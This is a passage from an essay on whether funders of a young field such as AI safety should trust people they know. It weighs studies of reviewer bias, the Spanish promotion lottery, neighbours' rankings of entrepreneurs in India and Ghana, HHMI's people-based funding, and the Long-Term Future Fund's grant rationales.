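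Li found that reviewers were both more biased and better informed about work in their own area, and that the benefit of their expertise "weakly" outweighed the harm from their bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives Li's estimate that excluding closely related reviewers would lower the average quality of NIH-funded projects by about 3 percent, for example from 100 citations per project to 97.

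That is a small gain from two larger effects that mostly cancel out. The estimate also leaves out some costs of bias. Li told the American Economic Association that minority students, or students at rural institutions, might see a "clubby" field and decide not to enter it, so they would never appear in a study of applicants. Love's *when the experts are biased* quotes a similar worry, that researchers who expect bias will put less work into their research and applications.

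The result is also weak evidence about friendship. Li counted reviewers as related if they had cited the applicant in the previous five years, but people often cite researchers they have never met and may not cite colleagues they know well. Li's related reviewers knew the applicant's track record and topic, and their bias may have been loyalty to a subfield. The study therefore supports letting specialists choose among applicants, as Karnofsky wanted, more than letting them choose people they know.

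Evaluators don't always favor their own subfield. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a grant competition at a leading research university that randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. *Evaluating New Ideas* (2014), a summary of an earlier version, reports that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise and on highly novel ones. Perhaps specialists notice more flaws, or see the applicant as a competitor. Li's reviewers had found the applicant's work useful enough to cite, which may explain why they favored work close to their own.

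### A lottery for Spanish professorships

Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, studied people who actually knew one another. From 2002 to 2006, academics had to pass a national exam to become associate or full professors at Spanish public universities. The government had introduced the exam to make promotion more meritocratic. In the 1990s, internal candidates had filled 93 percent of tenured university positions.

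Officials chose each committee of seven by lottery from all the eligible professors in the discipline. Two candidates could therefore have the same chance of facing their own thesis adviser, but only one would. Because chance decided which one did, researchers could treat any gap in their success as an effect of the connection. Zinovyeva and Bagues's 2012 draft of the paper covers 967 exams, with about ten candidates for every position.

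The study separates strong ties from weak ones. A strong tie is an adviser, a coauthor or a colleague from the same university. A weak tie is, for example, a professor who sat on the candidate's thesis committee or served with the candidate on someone else's.

About 11 percent of candidates succeeded. In the draft, having an adviser or coauthor on the committee raised a candidate's chances by 78 percent, a colleague by 35 percent and a weak tie by 19 percent. Having an adviser or coauthor there helped about as much as being one standard deviation better in publications, citations, doctoral students and thesis committees combined. More distant links, such as having had the same adviser as a committee member, made no detectable difference.

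Evaluators with a very close personal connection to a candidate were supposed to abstain. The lottery assigned 832 professors to judge their own former doctoral students, and only 22 of them resigned.

To find out why connections helped, Zinovyeva and Bagues looked at the research that successful candidates produced over the next five years. Those who had passed with an adviser, coauthor or colleague on the committee had weaker records than other successful candidates, both before and after the exam. If the committee had seen hidden promise in them, their records should have caught up. In the published paper, Zinovyeva and Bagues conclude that for strong ties, bias outweighs any gain in information, whereas weak ties "may improve" selection.

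The word "may" is more cautious than the wording of the draft, which reported that candidates who passed with a weak tie went on to do more research than other successful candidates. The published version found no detectable difference in their later research, though new associate professors with weak ties were more likely to become full professors eventually. Those later promotions are only modest evidence of merit, since connections also helped people become full professors.

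Advisers might still have known something valuable that publications don't show, such as who teaches well or helps colleagues. Zinovyeva and Bagues accept this possibility but doubt that it explains such a large advantage, since evaluators said in a survey that publications in indexed journals mattered most. This reply works for Spanish universities but would be weaker in a pre-paradigmatic field, where a funder may have good reasons to value things that don't appear in journals.

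### Why private knowledge makes decisions look random

Another weakness of comparing later careers is that a promotion can itself affect how much research someone does, and it may affect people with powerful friends differently. Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, therefore reanalyzed the Spanish exams using only what was known when the committees decided.

Their method starts from how well a candidate's CV predicts the result. If committee members know things about a candidate that aren't on the CV, the candidate will sometimes do better than the CV suggests and sometimes worse. To a researcher who sees only CVs, the committee's decisions about such candidates look more random. Favors don't have this effect. They simply lower the pass mark. In the simplest version of the model, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

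chance for an unconnected candidate = Φ((CV − pass mark) / s)

chance for a connected candidate = Φ((CV + favor − pass mark) / (s × m))

Here "CV" is the ability that a candidate's record predicts. The spread s comes from things the committee sees in every candidate but the researcher doesn't, such as exam performance. The multiplier m is 1 if the committee has no private knowledge of connected candidates, and larger if it has some.

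An invented example shows how the two effects differ. It sets s to 1 and compares a favor of 0.2 with private knowledge that makes m 1.25.

| | No connection | Favor only | Private knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate one unit below the pass mark | 15.9% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Candidate one unit above the pass mark | 84.1% | 88.5% | 78.8% |

Researchers couldn't tell favoritism from inside knowledge by looking at weaker candidates. For stronger candidates, favoritism raises the chance of success and inside knowledge lowers it, because someone who already looks excellent has little to gain from good news and a lot to lose from bad news. A committee that uses real inside knowledge will therefore sometimes reject an acquaintance with an impressive CV.

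Bramoullé and Huremović estimated the effects of information and favors for candidates who could have drawn a connected evaluator but didn't. Their average chance of success was 8 percent, and a connection would have raised it by 80 percent. Information accounted for 63 percent of the benefit at the associate professor level, while favors accounted for 71 percent at the full professor level.

Like the original study, these results show that strong ties attract favors and that the clearest benefit of weak ties is information about candidates for associate professor. They also show, as the original comparison couldn't, that strong ties carried real information about these candidates, although favors had a larger effect, and that weak ties aren't reliably impartial. Weak ties brought favors at the full professor level, perhaps because people who have been in a system for decades have had more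 chances to help one another.

The estimated split between information and favors depends heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model. If the researchers had assumed that CVs predict results equally well for all unconnected candidates, their overall estimate of the information effect would have disappeared, though their tests strongly reject that assumption. Only about 7 percent of candidates for associate professor had a weak tie on the committee, so the estimates for that group are imprecise. Bramoullé and Huremović also point out that a cautious committee might prefer candidates it knows because it is surer about them. Their method would count this as a favor, and comparing later careers could lead to the same mistake.

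In a later version of the paper, they applied the method to academic promotions in Italy and political careers in China, and again found that connections can both convey inside information and lead to favoritism.

Strong ties don't always lead to worse choices. Bramoullé and Huremović's 2018 version cites research on leading economics and finance journals, where papers by authors with connections to the editors tend to be cited more. An editor who publishes a friend's bad paper damages the journal, and readers can see the paper. A Spanish professor who helped a former student had much less to lose, because the committee dissolved after the exam and another university might hire the student. *Meritocracy in a bureaucracy*, a study of Pakistan's administrative service, also found that senior officials with discretion over promotions tended to favor able juniors, despite widespread corruption.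 Evaluators' incentives may matter as much as how well they know the candidate.

### Neighbors who know who will use money well

Researchers in Spain could see evaluators' votes but not their honest opinions. An experiment in India came closer to measuring both. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested whether owners of tiny businesses know which of their neighbors would make the best use of a cash grant.

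In a November 2020 draft, Hussam and colleagues report recruiting 1,345 entrepreneurs in the city of Amravati, many of them tailors, food sellers and grocers, and putting them into groups of about five near neighbors. Each entrepreneur ranked the members of their group, including themselves, by how much they expected a $100 grant to increase each business's monthly profits. The researchers then gave grants to a random third of the entrepreneurs. They measured the effect of the grants by comparing people who received them with similarly ranked people who didn't.

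On average, a $100 grant earned $9.40 per month, a return of 9.4 percent. For people whose peers had ranked them in the top third, the estimated monthly return was between 24 and 30 percent. In a January 2020 abstract, Hussam and colleagues add that the returns for the middle and bottom thirds could have been zero. Following the rankings would have produced roughly three times the return of giving grants at random.

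The Amravati evidence is the strongest here that acquaintance can reveal potential, and it comes from people who were close. Group members reported visiting one another 22 times in the previous month, and two-thirds had a relative or close friend in the group. They were at least as close as the colleagues in Spain, where bias outweighed whatever close colleagues knew, but they made very useful predictions when they had no reason to distort them.

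In the same experiment, the researchers told a random half of the groups that their rankings would help decide who got the grants, and the other half that the rankings were only for research. When money was at stake, the correlation between people's rankings and the truth was 30 to 34 percent lower. People moved themselves, their relatives and their close friends up the list, but they did not do the same for influential members of the community.

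These two findings come from different questions. To keep the rankings of expected returns honest, the researchers never let them affect the grants. They measured the distortion in rankings of income, profits and assets instead. So the experiment doesn't show how well neighbors would pick the best grantees if they knew their picks would be funded, which is a referee's usual situation.

Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings from the original data. The findings also held when they treated outliers differently and divided people into quarters instead of thirds. They found one coding error, in a table that compared the neighbors' rankings with ordinary facts about each entrepreneur, such as age, education, business assets and recent sales. It didn't change the paper's overall conclusions, but the corrected table bears directly on personal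 trust:

| How the researchers chose the top third | Monthly return, measured by profits |
|---|---|
| Neighbors' rankings | 24.2% |
| Facts about the person and business | 25.8% |
| Both together | 37.8% |

The original paper described the two sources as about equally informative. According to the correction, the facts are the better guide if a funder can use only one. For predicting profits, though, using both was clearly better than using the facts alone. This suggests using acquaintance to supplement the track record, not to replace it. But the researchers could work out how to weigh the facts only because they had seen what the grants achieved. The neighbors needed no such data, which is an advantage for a funder whose results take years to appear.

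### Paying people to be honest

The researchers then tried to undo the distortion, partly by paying for honest rankings. They used a rule called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so they could pay people without waiting to see whose rankings were accurate.

Suppose researchers ask Ravi, Sunita and Deepak whether a certain tailor runs a good business. Each of them answers yes or no, and also predicts what share of their neighbors will say yes. Ravi earns one payment for predicting Deepak's answer well. For a further payment, the researchers take Sunita's prediction, say 50 percent, and raise it to 60 if Ravi said yes or lower it to 40 if he said no. They pay Ravi more if the adjusted prediction is closer to Deepak's answer. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0,

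payment = 1 − (answer − prediction)²

If Ravi thinks the tailor is good, he has some reason to expect that others do too. If he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Deepak will say yes, saying yes earns Ravi 0.76 on average and saying no earns him 0.72. If he thinks the tailor is bad and puts the chance at 40 percent, saying no earns him 0.76 and saying yes earns him 0.72. Either way, he earns more by saying what he believes. These figures are invented. The study applied the rule to full rankings by treating each ranking as a series of yes-or-no questions.

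Few participants could have followed this arithmetic, so the researchers told them that they could do no better than tell the truth. An earlier experiment with similar people had found that this worked about as well as simply paying for rankings that later proved accurate.

Payments made people's rankings of others substantially more accurate and reduced favoritism toward relatives and close friends, but did little for the accuracy of their rankings of themselves. Half of the groups also had to give their rankings where the other members could see them. This improved accuracy when no grant was at stake, but had no detectable effect when a grant gave people a motive to lie. The researchers suggest that the second estimate may just be imprecise. They conclude in the published paper that simple methods can restore honest reporting. The evidence for this is good for payments but weak for making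 rankings public.

A foundation could, in principle, pay referees for research grants small amounts under the same rule, by asking several people about each applicant and having them predict one another's answers. But the rule rewards referees for saying what they believe, even when they are wrong. If every referee sincerely overrates an applicant because they all like the applicant's views, they will be paid for honest answers that mislead the funder. Payments address only the favoritism that people know about and could stop, so they also can't correct grantmakers' sincere overconfidence in their own friends.

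### Getting to know strangers on purpose

In all of these studies, people already knew one another. Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026), in *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information*, are testing whether a funder can itself create useful acquaintance. They are working with a Ghanaian government program that gives small firms grants, advice and contacts. Most attempts to use the information such programs collect to predict which firms will succeed have failed.

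The researchers extended the program's classroom training from one day to four, with groups of 10 to 20 business owners. About seven months later, they brought 333 of the owners together in groups of six for "speed dating", a series of guided 20-minute conversations. The owners remembered 98 percent of their conversation partners from the training. They had a professional or personal relationship with about a third of those they remembered, and had formed more than half of these relationships through the program. Only 14 percent had known each other beforehand.

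After the conversations, the owners ranked one another. Their rankings matched the facts quite well for education, business size and profits, though a person can find out a firm's current profits by asking. Nobody yet knows whether the rankings predict which firms will grow, and Awadey and colleagues warn that predicting the future is much harder. They are still collecting the data, and are also testing whether these new acquaintances distort their predictions when money is at stake.

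One reason for caution is that the students in Dana, Dawes and Peterson's experiments became more confident after 20-minute conversations but no more accurate. The Ghanaian owners had also spent four days in class together, which is closer to watching someone work than a short conversation is. If their predictions prove accurate, funders will have less excuse for relying on people they already know.

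### Where people disagree about the outcome

| Setting | Kind of tie | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH grants (Li) | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Citations to papers published soon after the review | More bias and more information; quality about 3% lower without related reviewers |
| Spanish exams (Zinovyeva and Bagues) | Strong: adviser, coauthor, colleague | Research over the next five years | Bias outweighs information |
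| Spanish exams (Zinovyeva and Bagues) | Weak: for example, thesis committee | Research over the next five years | May improve selection |
| Spanish exams (Bramoullé and Huremović) | Strong and weak | None; how well CVs predict decisions | Both effects for associate professors; mainly favors for full professors |
| Businesses in India (Hussam and colleagues) | Neighbors, including relatives and friends | Business returns after random grants | 24–30% a month for the top third, 9.4% on average |
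| Businesses in India (Hussam and colleagues) | Neighbors, including relatives and friends | Actual income, profits and assets | Accuracy 30–34% lower when money is at stake |
| Businesses in Ghana (Awadey and colleagues) | New ties from training and short meetings | Current education, size and profits | Owners learn facts; predictions still untested |

Li's result is the hardest of these to apply to a pre-paradigmatic field. Like Li and Agha's study, it relies on citations. It also counts them for research that was nearly complete, whereas a funder of AI safety may have to judge an idea nobody has tried.

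The Indian findings on accuracy depend on prompt feedback, since neighbors can see how many customers a grocer has. Grantmakers rarely get such feedback when the quality of research is hard to judge. The findings on distortion probably apply better to research funding, since people can help a friend get money without knowing which research is good.

The same is true of favoritism in Spain, and two details of Zinovyeva and Bagues's draft suggest that it could be worse in a young field. Strong ties were more common and more helpful in small disciplines. In law, publications in indexed journals didn't seem to affect promotions, and direct connections mattered about twice as much as in the average discipline. Spanish legal scholars rarely publish in such journals, so the committees may have used other standards that the researchers couldn't see. But critics of personal trust would expect this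 pattern where evaluators have no shared measure of good work.

Defenders of personal trust can point out that connections provided information about candidates for associate professor, who had short records, but little or none about candidates for full professor, whose work anyone could look up. Many applicants for AI safety grants are at least as early in their careers as the associate professor candidates, so what a former supervisor or colleague knows about them could be very useful. A funder has less reason to rely on friendship when the applicant has ten years of published work.

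In both the NIH and Spain, the connected person also had only a share of the decision. A Spanish adviser had one vote in seven, and a related NIH reviewer had to persuade a committee of dozens. A grantmaker who decides almost alone has nobody to outvote them. So even if this grantmaker learns as much from acquaintance as the committees did, the accompanying bias could do more damage.

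## What funding people instead of projects has shown in science

Few grantmakers in academic science decide almost alone, but several science funders have given up control in another way, by choosing a scientist, paying for years of work, and letting the scientist decide what to study. Supporters call this funding "people, not projects", a slogan that covers two separate decisions, choosing scientists and leaving them free. Defenders of personal trust often cite this kind of funding. They argue that if trusting good scientists to follow their own judgment gets better results even in biology, where standards are settled, a funder of AI safety research seems to have even more reason to do the same.

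The best evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organization that employs leading biomedical researchers while they stay at their universities. According to HHMI, more than 30 of its current or former investigators have won Nobel Prizes. The freedom to choose their own projects may have helped them make their discoveries, or HHMI may be good at finding people who would have made them anyway.

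### Why freedom might help

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tried to separate these explanations in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2011). They started from Manso's theory that, to get people to try new methods, a funder should tolerate early failure, reward long-term success, and give good feedback along the way.

Suppose a scientist has two grant periods ahead. A familiar method will produce three good papers in each, or six in total. A new method has a 40 percent chance of working. If it works, it produces one good paper in the first period and 12 in the second. If it fails, it produces none in the first period, and the scientist returns to the familiar method and produces three in the second. The new method produces 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 3 = 7 good papers on average, so it is the better choice. But if the funder drops everyone with fewer than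 three good papers after the first period, a scientist who tries the new method loses the grant even if it works, and can expect only 0.4 good papers.

The drawback of patience is that early on the funder can't easily tell a scientist whose bold idea failed from one who did very little. Defenders of personal trust would say that this is why the funder has to know the person. Manso's theory relies on the later reward instead, since a scientist who does little in the early years will have no results to reward at the end.

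### HHMI investigators and NIH grantees

HHMI's practice came close to the theory. Most investigators in the study began with a five-year term. HHMI ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second. A scientist's publications since the last decision affected the second review but made no detectable difference to the first. HHMI funded the scientists it dropped for two more years while they looked for other support. The NIH instead funded particular projects, usually for three to five years, and stopped paying at once if it did not renew the grant.

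Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. The economists compared them with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young life scientists, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. HHMI's scientists were already exceptional, so ordinary NIH grantees would have made a poor comparison. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

Even these prizewinners had weaker records. Before their appointment, the HHMI scientists had published an average of 8.5 papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 percent of their year, against 3.7 for the prizewinners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's probability of appointment, *p*, from highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and a few other facts. They then gave each prizewinner a weight:

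weight = p / (1 − p)

A prizewinner with a 50 percent chance of appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10 percent chance has a weight of 0.11. The economists dropped four HHMI scientists whose records were too strong to match and 45 prizewinners who had almost no chance of appointment.

Finally, they compared changes in output instead of levels. They took the rise in the HHMI scientists' output after appointment and subtracted the rise in the weighted prizewinners' output over the same years. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as a greater appetite for work.

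| Papers | Simple comparison | Changes, unweighted | Changes, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +52% | +19% | +39% |
| Most-cited 5 percent | +108% | +34% | +55% |
| Most-cited 1 percent | +162% | +44% | +97% |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the last column. In every column the effect is largest for the most-cited papers, as we would expect if freedom leads to major discoveries. The groups stayed close for about three years after appointment, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five, which fits the idea that new lines of research take time to produce results. But the study is small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 97 percent figure runs from roughly 23 to 215 percent.

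The HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more "flops" than the prizewinners. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked lower in citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The economists emphasize this result because more failures would not be expected if HHMI had merely picked brilliant people and taken the credit.

The HHMI scientists' higher number of flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems, because people who publish more papers will have more flops even if they take no extra risks. By one pair of comparable estimates, the HHMI scientists published 26 percent more papers and had 31 percent more flops, so their share of flops was nearly the same as the comparison group's. When Azoulay and colleagues counted papers in the bottom quarter of the whole field by citations, they found no clear difference between the groups.

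The evidence on research topics is a little better. Of the keywords on the HHMI scientists' later papers, 8.5 percent had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 percent for the prizewinners. A wider range of journals cited the HHMI scientists' work. NIH reviewers gave their grant applications worse scores than the prizewinners' applications. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that NIH panels discourage exploration, though they concede that the HHMI scientists may have put less effort into applications they didn't badly need to win.

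### Better conditions or better scientists

The effect is suspiciously large, according to a critique on the science blog Nintil. By a rough statistical measure, the model used for matching explained only 16 percent of the variation in whom HHMI appointed. HHMI's judges had looked closely at each nominee's work and plans, so they may have noticed promise that citation counts don't reflect.

Nintil compares the problem to picking fund managers by their returns over the past five years. The records of skilled and lucky managers look the same, but the lucky ones later fall back toward the average. If the HHMI scientists were mostly skilled and the matched prizewinners included more lucky ones, the HHMI group would pull ahead even without HHMI's help. The matched prizewinners' output of top papers did decline.

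If this criticism is right, HHMI deserves less credit for giving scientists freedom and more for choosing them. That would support the view that good judges can see more in a scientist than the record shows.

Nintil also points to the lower figure of 44 percent, from the unweighted comparison of changes, though even that would be a large benefit. Azoulay and colleagues reasonably argue that this comparison probably understates the effect, because HHMI tended to appoint people after unusually productive years, and output often falls back after a peak.

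The gap is smaller against a stronger comparison group. MIT News reported in 2009 that the HHMI scientists had published about three times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the prizewinners, before any matching. They had published only 50 percent more such papers than 92 scientists with the NIH's MERIT award, which extends the grants of its best-scoring researchers, and about the same number in the top 5 percent. Some of HHMI's apparent effect may therefore have come from choosing stronger scientists. But MERIT scientists also had longer funding than most, so they may have had some of the same benefit.

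The generous budgets of HHMI's scientists are another possible explanation. Per dollar, the scientists published no more papers than NIH grantees. Azoulay (2015), in *Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health*, a teaching case for management students, lists this among the study's weaknesses. Without complete budget data, nobody could tell whether the scientists had benefited from the freedom or from the funding. Azoulay also notes that HHMI chose about 20 people a year, while the NIH's standard grant alone went to about 2,000 new investigators.

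The original paper gave reasons for caution about copying HHMI on a larger scale. HHMI's detailed feedback takes up elite scientists' time and might get worse if they had to give it to many more people. Results for researchers of exceptional promise may also not hold for everyone else. Azoulay told MIT News that the study was "the first word on the topic, not the last" and did not imply that the NIH should become another HHMI.

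The NIH has tried a similar approach on a small scale with its Director's Pioneer Award, which gives scientists five years of funding based on a CV and a broad outline of their plans. Nintil reviews an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by the winners and several comparison groups. The winners did about as well as HHMI investigators. Finalists who had missed the award came next, followed by similar scientists with standard NIH grants.

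However, the money spent on these awards would have produced about twice as many publications, and usually more citations in total, if it had gone to randomly chosen standard grants. A hits-based funder might still prefer the Pioneers, whose best papers had more influence. But in an earlier evaluation, 80 percent of unsuccessful applicants had pursued at least part of their idea anyway, so the award may have made less difference than its winners' achievements suggest.

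Myers and Tham (*Money, Time, and Grant Design*, 2023) avoided the selection problem by asking professors at 150 American universities how a hypothetical grant, with its size and length varied at random, would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 percent changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do.

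People don't always know how they would behave, and an HHMI appointment is a much bigger change than one longer grant. Still, the result about tenure is a warning for young fields, where many researchers have no permanent job. A researcher whose salary runs out in a year has to impress the next funder, however much freedom the current one gives.

### How HHMI chose its scientists

In the early 1990s, each university could nominate only a few candidates for HHMI. A jury first narrowed the list, mainly by visible achievements. It looked for a highly cited paper that the candidate had written without a former mentor, to make sure the candidate's success did not depend on someone else. In Spain, by contrast, having a former adviser on the committee greatly improved a candidate's chances.

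By its 2013 competition, HHMI had dropped nominations and let researchers apply directly. Applicants sent a CV, five papers with a paragraph on the importance of each, and up to 3,000 words on their current and planned research. HHMI told them not to send reference letters and asked only semifinalists for references, two each. Distinguished scientists evaluated the applications, and the semifinalists then gave short talks to a final panel and HHMI's scientific leaders.

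Applicants also needed at least one active grant from a national peer-reviewed competition, such as an NIH R01. So the best-known program that funds people instead of projects accepted only applicants who had already won peer-reviewed funding for a project.

Some judges must have known some candidates, since leading biologists in a specialty usually meet. But HHMI didn't ask them to choose people they knew, and a stranger could have inspected most of the evidence. HHMI still chooses through competitions and does not consider unsolicited proposals.

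A competition based on track records can also be narrow. *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program* (Montanari, 2024) quotes a scientist who said they had learned that the next round would exclude Harvard, Stanford and Princeton in favor of universities with at most one current investigator. HHMI confirmed only that the round would have a new focus.

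Buck (2022) argues in *The Karikó problem* that funders who choose people instead of projects would probably have missed Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA led to two Covid-19 vaccines. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted her after the NIH had repeatedly refused her grants. She had no famous mentor to vouch for her and had spent about ten years on a problem that most people thought could not be solved, so a jury looking for proven stars would not have given her millions of dollars.

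Her story also gives some support to personal trust. A couple of years later, Karikó started talking to the immunologist Drew Weissman at an office copy machine. He became interested and invited her to work in his lab, where they made their main discovery. Weissman saw something that NIH panels had missed, but only because they happened to use the same copier. Buck proposes funding a much wider range of people and unpopular ideas, which would reach researchers who never have such luck.

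### Choosing by conversation

Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences program for over 20 years, relied on knowing scientists personally far more than HHMI did. In notes for new staff, which Nintil reproduces, he advised them to visit scientists at home and chat with fellowship candidates in their labs. He distrusted letters of recommendation because referees exaggerate, expecting other referees to do the same. He preferred to spend years winning the confidence of many "shrewd and hardheaded scientists" and to keep asking them about young researchers.

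This method is better than trusting one's friends because Weaver's staff could ask about people they had never met and compare what different scientists said over several years. A scientist who regularly talks about young colleagues, with no particular application in mind, also has less reason to exaggerate than someone writing a letter for a protégé.

But Weaver also thought personality mattered for its own sake. He described a man who was almost certainly the world's best expert on oak tree genetics, but who didn't bathe and swore so violently that most people refused to work with him. The man had no students and no job. Weaver was right that this would limit what the man could achieve, but a funder who thinks this way will sometimes reject an able person for being unpleasant. Weaver also told staff to fund only candidates they had no hesitation about, which is hard to combine with hits-based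 giving.

Donald Braben, a British physicist who ran Venture Research for the oil company BP from 1980 to 1990, used conversation to look for people whom other funders would reject. He thought that peer review favored accepted ideas, and he regretted that tenured academics could no longer find modest funds "without first having to commit themselves in writing", as Nintil quotes him. Researchers brought an idea to his small team, which talked with them at length about what they wanted to understand and why it mattered, instead of sending the idea to reviewers. Those the team chose were free to change direction. Nintil guesses that the decisions were 90 percent about the person and 10 percent about the project.

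By Braben's own count, more than a dozen of the few dozen groups he backed made discoveries that transformed their subjects. That would be an extraordinary success rate, but he both chose the groups and judged their results, and nobody tracked similar researchers he had turned down.

Braben's approach differs from funding acquaintances because applicants could begin as strangers, and he got to know them in order to decide. The experiments by Dana, Dawes and Peterson give reason to doubt how much anyone learns from talking to applicants, though long discussions of physics or chemistry with a physicist should reveal more than 20 minutes of small talk with a student.

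### Officials who can overrule the reviewers

Some public agencies let an official depart from reviewers' scores. One is the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, which follows the model of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA paid for the early internet and, as Azoulay recounts in the teaching case, presented itself as "100 geniuses connected by a travel agent". At ARPA-E, outside experts score proposals, but program directors, specialists on short appointments, can recommend a proposal even if others scored higher.

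Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that the directors used this power to favor proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 has the same average as one with three 3s, but only the first has an enthusiastic reviewer. Karnofsky had this kind of choice in mind when he complained that averaging leaves no room for unusual judgments.

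The finding shows that individual discretion can lead an agency to take more risks. It doesn't show that the directors knew the applicants, or that the enthusiastic reviewers were usually right. Directors also saw the experts' scores before deciding, so their judgment supplemented peer review.

Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness compared discretion with scores more directly in a 2020 study of the NIH's fellowships for postdoctoral researchers. Reviewers score the applicants, but NIH staff and institute leaders can fund them out of score order. Ginther and Heggeness found that the scores were better than the officials' choices at predicting who would go on to do high-quality science and run an independent research program.

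This is some evidence against the view that an experienced official can improve on a committee, particularly because the applicants were at an early stage, when track records are least informative. However, officials may have had other aims, such as supporting a neglected subject, and most had probably never worked with the applicants. The study therefore counts against unexplained discretion more than against first-hand knowledge.

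According to the Good Science Project, federal policy requires NIH institutes to give a written justification whenever they fund an application out of rank order. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* (2021) shows why those justifications might be worth reading. In one sample of applications scored between the 35th and 59th percentiles, the NIH funded about 119 from white scientists and none from Black scientists. Black scientists submit only about 1.5 percent of applications, so an even-handed process might have funded two or three of theirs, and zero could be due to chance. But a pattern like this is easy to miss when officials make each exception separately.

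The most worrying case is a 2017 competition in Kazakhstan. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,488 applications to it. Anonymous experts scored the applications, and panels of local science managers then made the final decisions. The scores explained little of who won. The most important factor was how close an applicant's organization was to the people deciding. Critics of personal trust would predict this pattern, although organizational closeness is not the same as friendship, and the managers may have known something useful about nearby institutes.

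### Recent schemes

Public funders that back people today mostly use formal competitions. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) awards Investigator Grants, which pay for a researcher's whole program for five years. When the scheme began in 2019, reviewers based 70 percent of the score on the applicant's track record and 30 percent on the knowledge their research might produce. The timetable in *Key changes for the 2025 Investigator Grants scheme* put reviewers' declarations of conflicts of interest and suitability several weeks before assessment began, so their connections to applicants were to be dealt with before anyone gave a score.

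Canada's public agency for health research decided to end its seven-year Foundation Grants, which funded people rather than projects. According to Nintil, it did so because the money was split unequally between men and women, and among research areas and institutions. Nintil found no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

HHMI, a private funder, widened its program for early-career scientists in 2026. Candidates can now apply from two years before they seek a faculty position until seven years after getting one. Some of these applicants will have short records, so HHMI's situation is now closer to that of AI safety funders. The Packard Foundation (2026) named 20 new fellows in October. Its earlier fellows were among the prizewinners in Azoulay's comparison group.

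Funding people instead of projects hasn't ended grantsmanship. UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions* offers faculty individual help with planning and revising their applications to HHMI. Researchers at universities that offer such help have an advantage unrelated to their science, as do applicants who know a grantmaker.

### What a funder of a young field can take from this

The case for giving researchers freedom after selecting them is fairly good, even though nobody has cleanly separated the effect of freedom from the effects of money and talent. A funder could reasonably copy HHMI's combination of a long first term, a lenient first review and a strict second one. The strict review is harder to copy in a pre-paradigmatic field, because HHMI's judges largely agreed on what an important discovery in biology looked like. Without that agreement, a funder can still be patient, but it has a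 weaker check on people who use their freedom badly.

The evidence on letting one person decide is mixed. ARPA-E's directors took risks that an average reviewer score would have ruled out, while NIH officials chose fellows less well than the reviewers did. One person's judgment probably works best when they know the subject, see what the reviewers thought, and have to explain any disagreement with them.

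None of these programs tested whether funders do better by backing people they already know. That would require comparing acquaintances with equally promising strangers who got the same money and freedom. Weaver and Braben came closest to relying on acquaintance, but both set out to learn about people they hadn't met. HHMI asked applicants for five papers and didn't want to see a reference until the semifinals, so its success is weak evidence that funders should trust their friends.

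## How a funder can find out whether its trust was deserved

A funder can track how often its own trust proves right, without waiting for somebody to run that comparison. A grantmaker who gives "I trust her" as a reason for a grant is predicting something that can be checked later, for instance that she will finish the work, admit it if the idea fails, or get a result that other researchers build on. Open Philanthropy saw the need for such checks early. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a member of its staff, acknowledged that its grants depended heavily on subjective judgments, including judgments of what grantees could do.

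### What the Long-Term Future Fund wrote down

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published more than most funders do about its trust in people. The Centre for Effective Altruism started the fund in 2017 to pool donors' money, and a few part-time managers chose the grants, which went increasingly to AI safety. In spring 2019 it paid $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). The managers voted independently and then discussed the applications until they agreed.

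For each grant, the manager who was most excited about it explained why, and many of the reasons were personal. One manager recommended three independent researchers partly because the manager "personally learn[s] a lot" from talking with each of them. One of the three had founded a software company with that manager. Another manager doubted that a doctoral student's topic would lead to much progress on the main problems of AI safety, but admired how the student worked. Other researchers, whose judgment the manager trusted, were excited about the topic, and without that the manager probably would not have supported the student.

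The managers also funded strangers. One grant paid for books for contestants at mathematical olympiads. The manager who recommended it admitted not knowing the applicant and called the lack of information about the team the weakest part of the case for it.

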